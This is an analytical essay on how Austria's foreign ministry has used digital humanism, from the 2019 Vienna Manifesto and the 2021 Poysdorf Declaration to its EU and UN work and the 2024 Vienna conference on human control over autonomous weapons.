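# Digital humanism in Austrian foreign policy

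## What digital humanism means and where Austrian diplomacy can apply it

Digital humanism is the view that people should shape digital technology according to human values and needs, instead of letting the technology shape them. A group of academics, most of them computer scientists, set it out in the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism in May 2019. Austria's 2020 coalition agreement listed digital humanism as a topic, as Prem notes in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024), and in June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed the Poysdorf Declaration on the subject.

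### From a workshop to a manifesto

In 2018, before the manifesto existed, Vienna's city government commissioned a study of local activities that might contribute to a digital strategy. *The Digital Humanism Initiative in Vienna* (2020) summarises the study and explains that the city wanted an alternative to technocratic plans for digitalisation, one that suited its humanistic tradition.

The Faculty of Informatics at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, then held an international workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019, with support from the Vienna Science and Technology Fund and the city's department for economic affairs, labour and statistics. More than 100 people from universities, public bodies, industry and civil society attended, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. Hannes Werthner, the faculty's dean and the main organiser, wanted a critical dialogue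 between disciplines that would then reach politics. Others doubted how much this would achieve, including James Larus, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, who thought that "Pleas for restraint and ethics might have little weight in the commercial race", as Vitt reported in *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (2019).

Participants discussed a draft manifesto in the closing session and finished it online over the following weeks. The published text, TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), lists 32 authors, with Werthner first and Larus among them. Two worked for the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, and none gave a ministry as an affiliation. By February 2025 the manifesto had 1,269 signatories worldwide (Vickers and Aumair, *Volkshochschulen im KI Zeitalter*, 2025), which is modest for a text that anyone can sign online.

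### The eleven principles

The manifesto opens with a line from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web: "The system is failing". The complaints that follow date from 2019 and concern monopolies on the Web, extremism on social media, filter bubbles, lost privacy and surveillance. The manifesto then sets out eleven principles, the last six of which deal with research, professional responsibility and education. Under these, for example, computer scientists should work with other disciplines, and schools should teach the social effects of computing early.

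The first five principles have more to do with government. Under the first, designers should build technology that promotes democracy and inclusion. The second concerns privacy and free speech, and TU Wien's PDF edition includes a sentence, missing from the web page, on the need to alter social media and online platforms to protect both. The third is a call for effective laws, after broad public debate, to secure accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency in software. Under the fourth, regulators should act against technology monopolies and restore competition.

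The fifth principle matters most for foreign policy. Under this principle, decisions that could affect individual or collective human rights "must continue to be made by humans", who must be responsible and accountable for them. Software may support these decision-makers but not replace them.

This rule is very broad. It applies to any decision with the potential to affect human rights, so it plausibly covers a refused loan or a deleted post as well as a parole ruling. The manifesto lists no exceptions and doesn't explain when a person has really made a decision and when she has only confirmed what the software proposed. A slightly edited German text, Werthner's *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus* (2019), which the journal *Medienimpulse* printed in 2026, uses "haftbar" (liable) where the English has "accountable". "Haftbar" is the stronger legal term, but it doesn't clarify when a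 person has really made the decision.

The manifesto does not mention weapons, war or armed forces. Its fifth principle still applies to weapons, because a machine that selects a person to kill affects the right to life. Tamburrini (2021), one of the manifesto's 32 authors, drew that inference in *Digital Humanism and Global Issues in AI Ethics*, arguing that any true humanism must prize peace and that digital humanism has a central role in regulating military AI. The manifesto is concerned with human rights, however, while arms negotiators work mostly with the law of armed conflict. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary.

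### Transhumanism, AI ethics and an earlier digital humanism

In Prem's account, digital humanists accept human beings as they are and try to improve technology, and they hold that machines and people differ in ways that matter. Transhumanists, by contrast, want to improve people through implants, bioengineering and other technology, perhaps to the point of defeating death.

Digital humanism is harder to distinguish from AI ethics. Prem, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who takes part in the movement, argues that work on a single problem such as AI ethics or privacy misses how the problems are connected. Cheap hardware made platforms possible, platforms collected personal data, the data fed models that predict behaviour, and those models made a few companies powerful. Digital humanists therefore want to address the power of companies as well as the behaviour of their software. The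 two fields overlap widely on individual rules. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI also contains the rule that people should not cede life and death decisions to AI systems, as Digital Watch's *Human life and embodiment* records, so a diplomat can defend that rule without the Vienna Manifesto.

The term is older than the manifesto. The scholar Milad Doueihi wrote of "humanisme numérique" in 2011, and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld published a German book called *Digitaler Humanismus* in 2018. In the English edition, *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld (2022) set their view against a "Silicon Valley ideology" that begins by improving human life and ends by leaving humans behind. Their main concern is what machines cannot do. They argue that software can only simulate moral judgment because it has no feelings or intentions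 of its own. The manifesto has less of this philosophy and far more about markets, regulation and universities. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also see technology as a tool that leaves the human condition unchanged, whereas the manifesto describes a "co-evolution of technology and humankind".

### A hard case: software that makes fewer mistakes

Suppose officials at a disability benefits agency get 80 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, and software that reads the same files gets 40 wrong. A wrongful refusal affects the right to social security, so under the fifth principle an official must decide and the software may only advise.

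If she always follows the software's advice, the agency makes 40 mistakes and her signature is a formality. If she ignores it, the agency makes 80. If she departs from it now and then, the agency makes fewer than 40 only if the software was wrong in more than half of those cases. The software is wrong in only 4 percent of the files, so she would have to be very good at spotting its errors.

The manifesto acknowledges that machines already surpass people in speed and precision at many tasks, and its third principle includes "prediction accuracy" among the aims of regulation. It does not say which should take priority when accuracy and human decision conflict. The German text of 2026 omits accuracy from that principle, which makes the conflict less visible but does not resolve it.

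Accountability is the most obvious reason for keeping the official. But the law could make the agency liable for its software's errors without requiring a person to decide each case, so accountability alone doesn't fully justify the rule. Prem reports that some digital humanists would go further and add a right to a human decision to the existing human rights. On that view, a machine's ruling wrongs the applicant even if it is correct. European data protection law already contains a weaker right of this kind, with exceptions.

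Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld have a different reason, which they illustrate with the film *I, Robot*. A robot that can save only one of two drowning people rescues a man with a 45 percent chance of survival and leaves a girl with an 11 percent chance. They object to making this calculation at all, because in a constitutional democracy each person has rights that no sum of benefits to others can outweigh. They reject driverless cars programmed to minimise total injuries for the same reason, and maintain that driver-assistance systems can deliver all the safety gains.

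The argument against full automation is strongest when saving one person means harming another. It is much weaker for decisions about benefits, where the more accurate answer is usually also the one that respects the applicant's rights. If driverless cars turn out to kill fewer people than assisted drivers do, defenders of the argument will have to accept the additional deaths to uphold their principle. Digital humanism creates a presumption against full automation and keeps a person answerable, but it doesn't settle how much extra error is acceptable as a result.

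The same problem arises with weapons. Tamburrini concedes that AI may make weapons more precise and so reduce military and civilian deaths. Some of his objections depend on machines making mistakes, and he cites an image recognition system that researchers tricked into taking a school bus for an ostrich. Better software could weaken those objections, but not his objection from human dignity, which is that no person decides that another should die.

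### What critics make of the term

Prem admits that digital humanism has no universally accepted definition. Its topics range from fake news to geopolitics, and its adherents disagree about basic matters. The manifesto calls for restoring competition in the market, while Fuchs (2022) questions capitalism itself and proposes a "Radical Digital Humanism" in *What Is Digital Humanism?*. Prem defends the breadth as deliberate because the problems are linked and need to be treated together. He concedes that, as a result, the movement has few technical alternatives to offer and engineers cannot yet use it as a guide for building systems.

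Others find the phrase contradictory. Computing rests on the idea that rules and numbers can model practically everything, including living beings, which puts people and machines on the same level. Humanism, by contrast, gives people a special place. Prem calls this an inherent paradox and doesn't claim to have removed it, but he argues that digital humanists can start from human dignity and still rethink what it requires as people and technology change together.

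Coeckelbergh (2024), writing as a "critical friend" in *What is digital humanism?*, criticises the same weakness. He argues that humanists since Descartes have tended to define the human as whatever is not a machine, and that digital humanists still do. He would like a version that is more political and less centred on humans alone. *Cyber Humanism in Education* (2025) similarly criticises digital humanism for keeping people and technology conceptually apart. This criticism applies more to Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld than to the manifesto, which refers to the co-evolution of people and technology.

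In *Exit (digital) humanity*, Lucci and Osti (2024) argue that the founding texts of digital humanism take for granted that the human being is a modern individual in a liberal, capitalist state. They point out that the manifesto addresses academics, industrial leaders, politicians and professional societies, not humanity as a whole. In a passage that Buongiorno (2024) quotes, defenders reply that digital humanism "certainly has no supremacy or colonial mission" and opposes colonial tendencies in today's technology. The intention may well be sincere, but all 32 of the manifesto's authors gave affiliations in Europe or the United States. For a foreign ministry that needs votes from every continent, this objection is more serious than the missing definition.

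Diplomats may find the term's vagueness useful. Blume and Rauchbauer (2022), in *How to Be A Digital Humanist in International Relations*, describe digital humanism as a possible "safe space" where ideological adversaries could find common ground. They suggest that even authoritarian governments have no interest in autonomous weapons they might lose control of. They are expressing a hope, and name no negotiation in which the term changed a government's position.

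### The ministry and its forums

Austria's Federal Ministry for European and International Affairs (BMEIA) conducts the country's diplomacy in the European Union and the United Nations. Karin Kneissl headed it when the manifesto appeared. Alexander Schallenberg, a career diplomat, served as minister from June 2019 to March 2025, except for about two months in late 2021 when he was chancellor and Michael Linhart replaced him. Beate Meinl-Reisinger, leader of the liberal party NEOS, succeeded him in March 2025. In 2020 Austria became the second country, after Denmark, to appoint a tech ambassador to Silicon Valley.

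The Human Rights Council in Geneva is the natural UN forum for digital rights issues such as privacy and surveillance. The General Assembly elects the Council's 47 member states for three-year terms, and Austria held a seat from 2019 to 2021. The Council can adopt resolutions by majority and commission reports, but it cannot oblige a government to change its laws.

Autonomous weapons are a separate case. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. A drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced its electronics. A person still activates an autonomous weapon, so the dispute is about human control over what happens afterwards, above all the choice of targets and the use of force. Taken literally, the manifesto's fifth principle would forbid any such weapon whose use could kill someone, perhaps including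 defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The ministry, which hosted an international conference on these weapons in Vienna in 2024, has had to work with finer distinctions than the principle provides.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose parties meet in Geneva. Its protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, and one from 1995 prohibits lasers designed to blind. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be a legally binding instrument, so the states that joined it would have to comply. But the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

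No state has such a veto in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament in New York. All UN members sit on the committee, which adopts resolutions by majority vote and sends them to the full Assembly. These resolutions don't bind states, but the Assembly can vote to open treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Austria helped bring about that treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

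## How the foreign ministry used digital humanism in European and UN forums

On 30 June 2021 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, and his Czech and Slovak counterparts, Jakub Kulhánek and Ivan Korčok, signed the Poysdorf Declaration in Poysdorf, Lower Austria. They met in the Slavkov format, a framework for regular talks that the three countries had set up in the Czech town of Slavkov in 2015. Austria was about to hand the chair to the Czech Republic, and the ministry used its last meeting as chair to win the two neighbours' support for digital humanism, an idea from Vienna's computer scientists.

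### What the ministers signed

According to Vitt's news report for TU Wien, *Digital Humanism: The Poysdorf Declaration*, the ministers acknowledged the opportunities of digitalisation alongside respect for human rights, condemned the misuse of digital technology for disinformation, and stressed the need for technology centred on people. The ministry's annual report for 2021, published by the Austrian Parliament, adds a more practical commitment: the three governments are to raise digital humanism more often in the EU, the UN, its cultural agency UNESCO, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). This political promise has no legal force, and neither account mentions a deadline, a budget or anyone responsible for checking progress.

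The ministers kept the manifesto's central idea and its concern for human rights. Kulhánek said at the meeting, "Technology should serve us and not the other way around". They gave more prominence to disinformation, which is not among the manifesto's opening complaints, and added a plan to take digital humanism to international organisations.

Both accounts omit the manifesto's harder demands, including action against technology monopolies and the rule that humans must make decisions affecting human rights. Short summaries leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that the declaration omitted them too. But omitting them would have made sense. The European Commission handles the big competition cases against technology companies, and foreign ministers have no say over computer science courses. Three governments can also agree to respect human rights much more easily than they can agree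 on which software to stop using.

Academics stayed involved. Hannes Raffaseder, a board member of the St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences, joined a panel discussion at Poysdorf, according to the university's *Poysdorf Declaration for Digital Humanism*. At least one Austrian diplomat took the manifesto's fifth principle, on human decisions, abroad. ICEGOV, an international conference on electronic government, announced a keynote on the manifesto and diplomacy by Walter Gehr, who began his career in the ministry. The announcement repeats the principle almost word for word.

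### A home in cultural diplomacy

The ministry stated its aims for digital humanism most clearly in relation to culture. At the end of 2020 it published a programme for its cultural work abroad that added two themes, ecology and sustainable business, and digitalisation and its effect on how people will live and work. In its 2021 annual report, the ministry wrote that digital humanism was playing a growing role within the second theme. It used the term in the manifesto's sense, and saw a part for Austrian art, culture and science in the tension between people and algorithms. Digital humanism was thus the ministry's preferred approach to digitalisation, which was the declared priority.

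The ministry also provided some funding. With Ars Electronica, an art and technology institution in Linz, it created a Digital Humanity Award for creative projects in digital media, and it gave more support to artists working on digital humanism. These were small parts of a large programme. Austria's cultural network, which included 30 cultural forums, held 4,370 events abroad in 2021, but the ministry did not list digital humanism events separately in that total.

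The most ambitious version of this cultural work came from Open Austria, the country's official representation in Silicon Valley. Blume and Rauchbauer, who both worked there, call it "cultural tech diplomacy" in *How to Be A Digital Humanist in International Relations*. Ordinary cultural diplomacy uses art to make a country attractive to other nations, but Open Austria directed its work at companies. It led The Grid, a network that brought artists and technologists together, and it wanted companies to open their research laboratories to artists and philosophers. The reasoning was that an artist in the laboratory might influence a product during its design, whereas regulators deal with products that already exist.

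Blume and Rauchbauer want an alliance with the big technology companies that share humanistic values, and they think it short-sighted to treat such companies only as a threat. Their position is very different from the manifesto's call to act against monopolies, though a diplomat posted to Silicon Valley has obvious reasons to maintain relations with the companies there. Vanessa Chang's 2020 study for The Grid, which they cite, found that companies held most of the power because they controlled artists' access to the technology. Blume and Rauchbauer do not name a product that any company changed because of the programme.

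According to the International Digital Security Forum's undated *Speaker Profile*, Claudia Reinprecht heads the ministry's unit in Vienna for transport, telecommunication, digital, tech and innovation diplomacy. Reinprecht is also the contact for Global Gateway, the EU's programme for investing in infrastructure abroad. A separate directorate runs cultural relations, and its officials gave digital humanism its most explicit role.

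### Brussels

Within months, on 16 November 2021, diplomats from the three governments' embassies in Belgium presented the declaration to Věra Jourová, the European Commission's commissioner for values and transparency, according to the Czech Foreign Ministry's *Meeting with the Commissioner Věra Jourová in the Slavkov format*. They also discussed disinformation and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

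In January 2022 Austria, the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Slovenia circulated a non-paper, an informal document that lets governments suggest ideas without committing to them. Its title refers to a "Human Rights-Based Approach to New and Emerging Digital Technologies" and does not mention digital humanism. The term appeared again on 3 March, when the three Slavkov countries (Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia) held a workshop in Brussels called "Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence". Their partner was the Vienna Science and Technology Fund, which had also supported the 2019 workshop that led to the manifesto.

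Plattform Industrie 4.0's programme, *Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence*, lists Prem for the introduction. The speakers listed for the first panel include Roberto Viola, who ran the Commission's digital department, and Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. The EU's institutions were working on that law at the time.

On 25 May the three delegations reported on the workshop to the other member states in a two-page note, the Council of the European Union's *High-level workshop on “Digital Humanism and Artificial Intelligence”* (2022). They wrote that all participants had agreed on the importance of digital humanism in EU digital policy, including in international forums and in negotiations on technical standards. They wanted clear rules to protect human rights from a technology's design through to its use, and they borrowed the manifesto's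 idea of a "co-evolution" of technology and society. The workshop was meant to outline a joint roadmap for research, politics and technology, but the note doesn't contain one. It also doesn't mention the AI Act, and the delegations didn't ask the other governments for a decision.

In its annual report for 2021, the ministry said it had pressed for an approach to AI based on human rights, both in the EU negotiations on the AI Act and in the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. The Council of Europe was then preparing a legal framework for AI, which became a treaty in 2024. The ministry's account of these efforts doesn't use the term digital humanism.

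EU foreign ministers adopted similar language in June 2023, when they approved conclusions on digital diplomacy that stress a "human-centric approach" based on human rights, especially for AI, as reported in Agence Europe's *Digital diplomacy, EU countries determined to advance a human-centric approach to technology*. This language cannot clearly be credited to the Poysdorf declaration, because the European Commission was already writing about "human-centric" AI in April 2019, a month before the manifesto appeared. EU foreign ministers had also discussed the geopolitics of digital technology as early as 12 July 2021, according to the Austrian Foreign Ministry's *EU; Tagung des Rates für Auswärtige Angelegenheiten am 12. Juli 2021; Bericht* (2021). That was twelve days after the declaration was signed, too soon for it to explain why the subject was on the agenda.

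### Geneva and the wider UN

Austria did its most substantial UN work on digital technology in the Human Rights Council. It belonged to two core groups there, one on human rights and new digital technologies and one on the right to privacy in the digital age. Core groups are small sets of states that draft a resolution and collect support for it. The annual report for 2021 describes the results of this work in Austria's last year on the Council.

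In the spring session Austria helped draft the resolution that renewed the mandate of the special rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who reports to the Council. The text covered automated decision-making, machine learning and facial recognition for the first time. On 15 June Austria, South Korea and other partners held an event with Schallenberg and Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, to prepare the resolution on new technologies. That resolution, which the Council adopted in the summer session, calls for better exchange between technology and human rights experts and for the technology industry to apply human rights standards. In the autumn session the Council adopted a further resolution on digital privacy by consensus.

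Austria also organized an online event with the UN's human rights office and its office on drugs and crime on how digital technology affects human rights in courts and prisons. This subject is closely related to the manifesto's concern with who makes a decision. In the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, Austria and Finland started a "Silicon Valley" task force for talks with global technology companies. The ministry reports all of this under human rights and new digital technologies, and digital humanism does not appear in that part of the report.

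There is less evidence that Austria influenced the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in September 2024. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, whose office supported the preparations, visited Vienna in early 2023. The ministry used his visit to launch a series of TechDiplomacy Talks. Peter Launsky-Tieffenthal, the ministry's most senior official, opened the first one, according to Vindobona's *Premiere for the TechDiplomacy Talk at the Austrian Foreign Ministry* (2023). The organisers hoped to find smart ways to regulate the technology industry that would protect privacy and human rights. Hosting Gill gave Austria a chance to be heard, but does not show that it shaped the text.

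### Would Austria have done it anyway?

A sceptic could say that digital humanism is a new name for existing policy. Austria has long made human rights a central theme of its diplomacy, and it would probably have defended privacy online even without a manifesto from computer scientists.

The ministry counted the Human Rights Council's resolution on new technologies, from the summer of 2021, as a great success, but the timing gives some reason to doubt that digital humanism shaped it. Austria joined the Council in January 2019, before the manifesto existed, and held its preparatory event for the resolution two weeks before the Poysdorf signing. This evidence is not conclusive, because the coalition agreement of 2020 had already listed digital humanism as a topic and officials could have had it in mind.

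The ministry's main argument on digital technology was that existing human rights law already applies to it, which requires no new philosophy. Its summary of the resolution omits the manifesto's most distinctive demand, that software must never replace the human decision-maker. At Poysdorf, Schallenberg had said that "The virtual space must not be a lawless space", and the human rights chapter of the annual report contains nearly the same sentence but not the term "digital humanism". The plainer language may also have suited partners such as South Korea, which had no connection with a movement from Vienna.

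The sceptic appears to be right about this initiative, or at least nothing in the ministry's own account contradicts the objection. The objection is less convincing for the Brussels workshop. Without the phrase "digital humanism", the three governments would have had little reason to hold that event with that Viennese fund and to have Prem introduce the subject. The same is true of the Digital Humanity Award. Digital humanism gave Austria a subject to convene people around and a link between its universities and its embassies, but its effect on rules is much harder to find.

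### From digital humanism to digital sovereignty

The ministry's vocabulary was already shifting before Schallenberg left office. Its yearbook on cultural work for 2022 and 2023, *Imagine Dignity* (2023), includes the essay "Imagine Dignity & Regeneration" by Christoph Thun-Hohenstein, the head of cultural relations. Dignity is related to digital humanism but is a broader theme. Schallenberg's foreword to the ministry's annual report for 2023, *Außen- und Europapolitischer Bericht 2023* (2025), covers Ukraine, Gaza, the Balkans and trade, and does not mention digital humanism. Later in the report, the ministry describes AI and climate change as the two great tasks on which the future of democracy depends, and asks artists to help renew democracy in response.

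Since Beate Meinl-Reisinger became foreign minister in March 2025, Austria's most prominent digital initiative in the EU has gone by the name of digital sovereignty, not digital humanism, and its sponsor has been the Federal Chancellery instead of the foreign ministry. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Austrian initiative* (2025) reports that a summit in Berlin adopted a declaration on digital sovereignty at Austria's initiative on 18 November 2025. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digital affairs in the Chancellery, had convened experts on the subject after consultations that summer on an Austrian charter.

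Digital sovereignty means that Europe should be able to run its own digital infrastructure without depending on foreign suppliers. The idea overlaps with the manifesto's complaint about monopolies. The declaration also has a humanist element, since sovereignty depends "not only on technologies and infrastructures, but also on people", according to Digital Watch's *Berlin Declaration for European Digital Sovereignty*, but that passage is about skills and education. A digitally sovereign European agency, running European software on European servers, could still breach the manifesto's fifth principle by letting the software refuse disability benefits without any official looking at the file.

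The Berlin declaration was mainly the Chancellery's project, so Meinl-Reisinger's ministry may still use the older term alongside the newer one. Digital humanism also still receives public money in Austria. FFG, the country's research funding agency, is paying for a national platform on the subject until March 2027, according to FFG's *Plattform Digitaler Humanismus*. The platform is meant to help people working on digital humanism develop common positions, but its funding comes from research policy and doesn't show what Austrian diplomats now call their work.

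## Human control over weapons: Austria's argument and the 2024 Vienna conference

Schallenberg linked digital humanism to autonomous weapons nine months before he signed the Poysdorf Declaration. Speaking for Austria in the UN General Assembly in September 2020, he warned of "killer-robots" that escape human control and announced a conference in Vienna on the problem. He then said that Austria's "call for a new digital humanism" needed one further reflection, and turned to nuclear weapons. He evidently counted weapons among the subjects of digital humanism, though he didn't define the term. The Austrian embassy's summary of the speech, in *Austria at the 75th U.N. General Assembly* (2020), mentions nuclear weapons but not autonomous weapons or digital humanism.

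### A link the ministry rarely draws

The ministry's later texts on these weapons use the vocabulary of disarmament. In a written answer to parliament, Schallenberg (2023) discussed them alongside "humanitarian disarmament", which starts from a weapon's effects on civilians, and addressed human rights in the digital sphere separately. The ministry did not use the term digital humanism in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General or in its remarks at UN consultations in May 2025. Alexander Kmentt, the ministry's disarmament director in 2024 and now ambassador in Geneva, did not use it either when he addressed Asian and Pacific governments in April 2026. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) bases his argument on humanitarian law, accountability and the danger of an arms race.

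Austria's argument for human control over weapons rests on an idea very similar to digital humanism. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian disarmament diplomat, wrote in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that one of the worst mistakes would be to take this technological change as a given, when people can determine and shape it. The ministry also raised autonomous weapons in its contribution to the Global Digital Compact, and in September 2022 Austria and Panama introduced the Human Rights Council's first resolution on new military technology. According to Schallenberg, the resolution requires that a human always make the decision to use force.

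Academics draw the link more openly. TU Wien and bidt, a Bavarian research institute, devoted a June 2024 session of their digital humanism lecture series to autonomous weapons, as announced in bidt's *DIGHUM lectures* (2024). Caroline Wörgötter, who headed the ministry's unit for conventional weapons, was on the panel, and Allison Stanger, one of the manifesto's authors, moderated.

Austria's disarmament record explains the policy better than digital humanism does. In 2019 the ministry held a conference in Vienna on explosive weapons in populated areas. Schallenberg credits it with prompting negotiations on a political declaration that 83 states signed in Dublin in 2022. The ministry used the same method for autonomous weapons.

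### "Humanity at the Crossroads"

The ministry first held a virtual conference on human control in September 2021. *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) describes it as a contribution to the CCW talks. The larger conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation", took place in Vienna's Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. The ministry wanted to raise awareness, build momentum for regulation and gather material for a report that the UN Secretary-General was preparing.

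Attendance figures differ slightly. Schallenberg's post on the opening day, which DailyAI reproduced, gives more than 900 guests from 142 states. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) gives over 1,000 from 144 countries and various organisations, and the ministry's later texts match the higher count.

Schallenberg opened the conference. The other speakers included Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, and Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of a Cambridge research centre on existential risk. Four expert panels covered the future of conflict, control and accountability under the law, human dignity, and "future human-technology relations". The United States, Russia and China made statements, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference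 on Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The fourth panel shows a shared interest in how people live with machines, but it is weak evidence that the ministry thought of the conference as digital humanism. Although the panel's title could have come from a digital humanism workshop, the ministry described a discussion of civilian lessons, arms races, terrorists and the threshold for war in the provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads* (Vienna Conference 2024, 2024). Kmentt co-moderated the panel. The five speakers, none of whom had written the manifesto, came from security studies, law, strategy and the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI.

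Kmentt read out the chair's summary at the end of the conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes its statement that "Human control must prevail in the use of force". The summary also warns that letting machines choose targets challenges the UN Charter, and it calls the present this generation's "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who helped invent nuclear weapons. Dawn's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons* reproduces the summary's warning that geopolitical tension could push a scientific breakthrough down "a very dangerous path".

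The summary ends with a commitment to work for "an international legal instrument", but it is not a treaty and does not legally bind any state. Austria issued it in its own name, as host, to record what the expert panels had discussed. The delegations did not negotiate the wording or vote on it. Austria (2025) told the UN consultations that forty states later associated themselves with the summary. They make up fewer than a third of the states that attended, and their endorsement is only political.

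### What Austria would prohibit and what it would regulate

Klare (2024) reports in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that the chair's summary described a "strong convergence" on a two-part approach. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully or that are ethically unacceptable, and regulate all others.

In its submission to the Secretary-General, Austria turned this into two specific prohibitions. One covers weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control. The other covers weapons that select and attack persons in a way that violates human dignity, the principles of humanity or the dictates of public conscience. The last two phrases come from the Martens Clause, a passage in the 1899 Hague Convention that protects people in war where no specific rule does.

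Every other autonomous weapon would need "meaningful human control". Austria breaks this down into conditions:

- The operator understands how the weapon functions.
- She has assessed the surroundings in which it will operate.
- She limits its duration, area, number of attacks and types of target as far as those surroundings require.

She must also be able to foresee the weapon's effects and judge them legally and morally. These conditions do not require her to approve each strike, so the ministry's position is less strict than the manifesto's fifth principle.

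Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, went further than Austria on one point by calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target humans directly. Austria would prohibit them only if they do so "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". The two proposals are the same if every machine that selects a person violates that person's dignity, but if only some do, Austria would allow the rest under regulation. In May 2025 Austria was still asking for more detailed work on the "rules and limits" for weapons aimed at people, which suggests that it had not settled the question.

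### Dignity and precision

Austria argues for a treaty on the grounds that machines should not decide over life and death, that existing humanitarian law does not prevent them from doing so, that binding rules would, and that those rules must be in place before the weapons spread.

The first premise is mainly about dignity. A weapon that selects a person from sensor data reduces that person to a data point, and it has no judgment or empathy that might stop it from attacking. Austria adds that only people can be held accountable for the use of force, since an algorithm cannot stand trial.

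Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't panic or want revenge and can hold their fire even at the risk of being destroyed. In 2018, the United States argued to the CCW's expert group that automated target identification could reduce harm to civilians. If they are right, some civilians will die because a human decision was required. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Christian Democrats, leaves room for this argument in a policy paper, writing that machines should not make life-and-death decisions if it can be avoided ("möglichst").

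Austria concedes that AI could help protect civilians, but doubts that a weapon working from statistical probabilities can recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering, because this depends on context and can change in seconds. Better software could eventually remove this doubt. Anyone who then relied on the argument from dignity alone would face the same difficulty as with driverless cars.

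Austria's proposal may sacrifice less precision than it seems to, because much of a modern weapon's precision comes from guidance, which steers it to a target that a person has chosen, and the proposal would not restrict guidance. A further difficulty for the dignity argument is that an artillery crew shelling a trench never sees the people it kills either, yet few governments regard artillery as an affront to dignity in itself. Austria's best answer is that someone decided to fire on that trench and can be asked to explain the decision.

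### Is existing law enough?

Austria accepts that international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that any weapon that cannot comply with it is already illegal. But it argues that the law was written for people and is neither sufficient nor clear enough for algorithms. Governments in Geneva disagree about what "control" and "predictability" require. States are supposed to review new weapons for legality, but a review cannot be more exact than the rules it applies. A commander who did not foresee what a weapon would do may lack the knowledge or intent required for a war crime conviction.

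The United States and Britain prefer voluntary constraints. Under a declaration that the US State Department released in November 2023, autonomous weapons are legitimate if their users obey international law and keep them within "a responsible human chain of command and control". The CCW's experts have also considered compiling the existing law in a non-binding document, according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. On this view, a commander who launches an indiscriminate attack breaks the law whatever weapon she uses, so a new treaty would add little.

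Spoljaric replied to this in Vienna that a commander must judge before an attack whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and can hardly do so without knowing what the weapon will strike, where and when. She added that states had adopted seven new treaties of humanitarian law in three decades, so new rules were not unusual. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* reports that Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, took a middle position. He said that existing law was not an "empty room", but he still wanted a binding instrument to clarify it.

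Spoljaric's example also supports the sceptics. If the commander cannot make the required judgment, existing law already forbids the attack. Austria's prohibition of unpredictable weapons would therefore mostly spell out what the law implies, which is useful to engineers and legal reviewers but not a large change. The prohibition concerning human targets would go further than existing law. No present rule clearly forbids a machine that kills enemy soldiers and nobody else, so a government that wants to outlaw one needs new law.

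### Definitions and absent powers

Bilgeri argues that soft law (declarations and codes of conduct) won't stop states from pushing the boundaries. A treaty, though, has to establish what it covers. The British government has declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons because it would be "a gift to our adversaries". Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called this an excuse and pointed out that the treaty on biological weapons has no precise definition either. But the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group told the Vienna conference that definitions were among the core questions still under discussion (Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference* (2024)).

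Austria defines autonomous weapons by what they do once activated, whatever technology they use. It would drop the usual adjective "lethal", since humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death. This makes the category very broad, but that does little harm because a weapon isn't illegal just for being in it. The main uncertainty is in the prohibitions, since two governments could agree on the definition and still argue for years over whether a particular drone's effects are "adequately" predictable.

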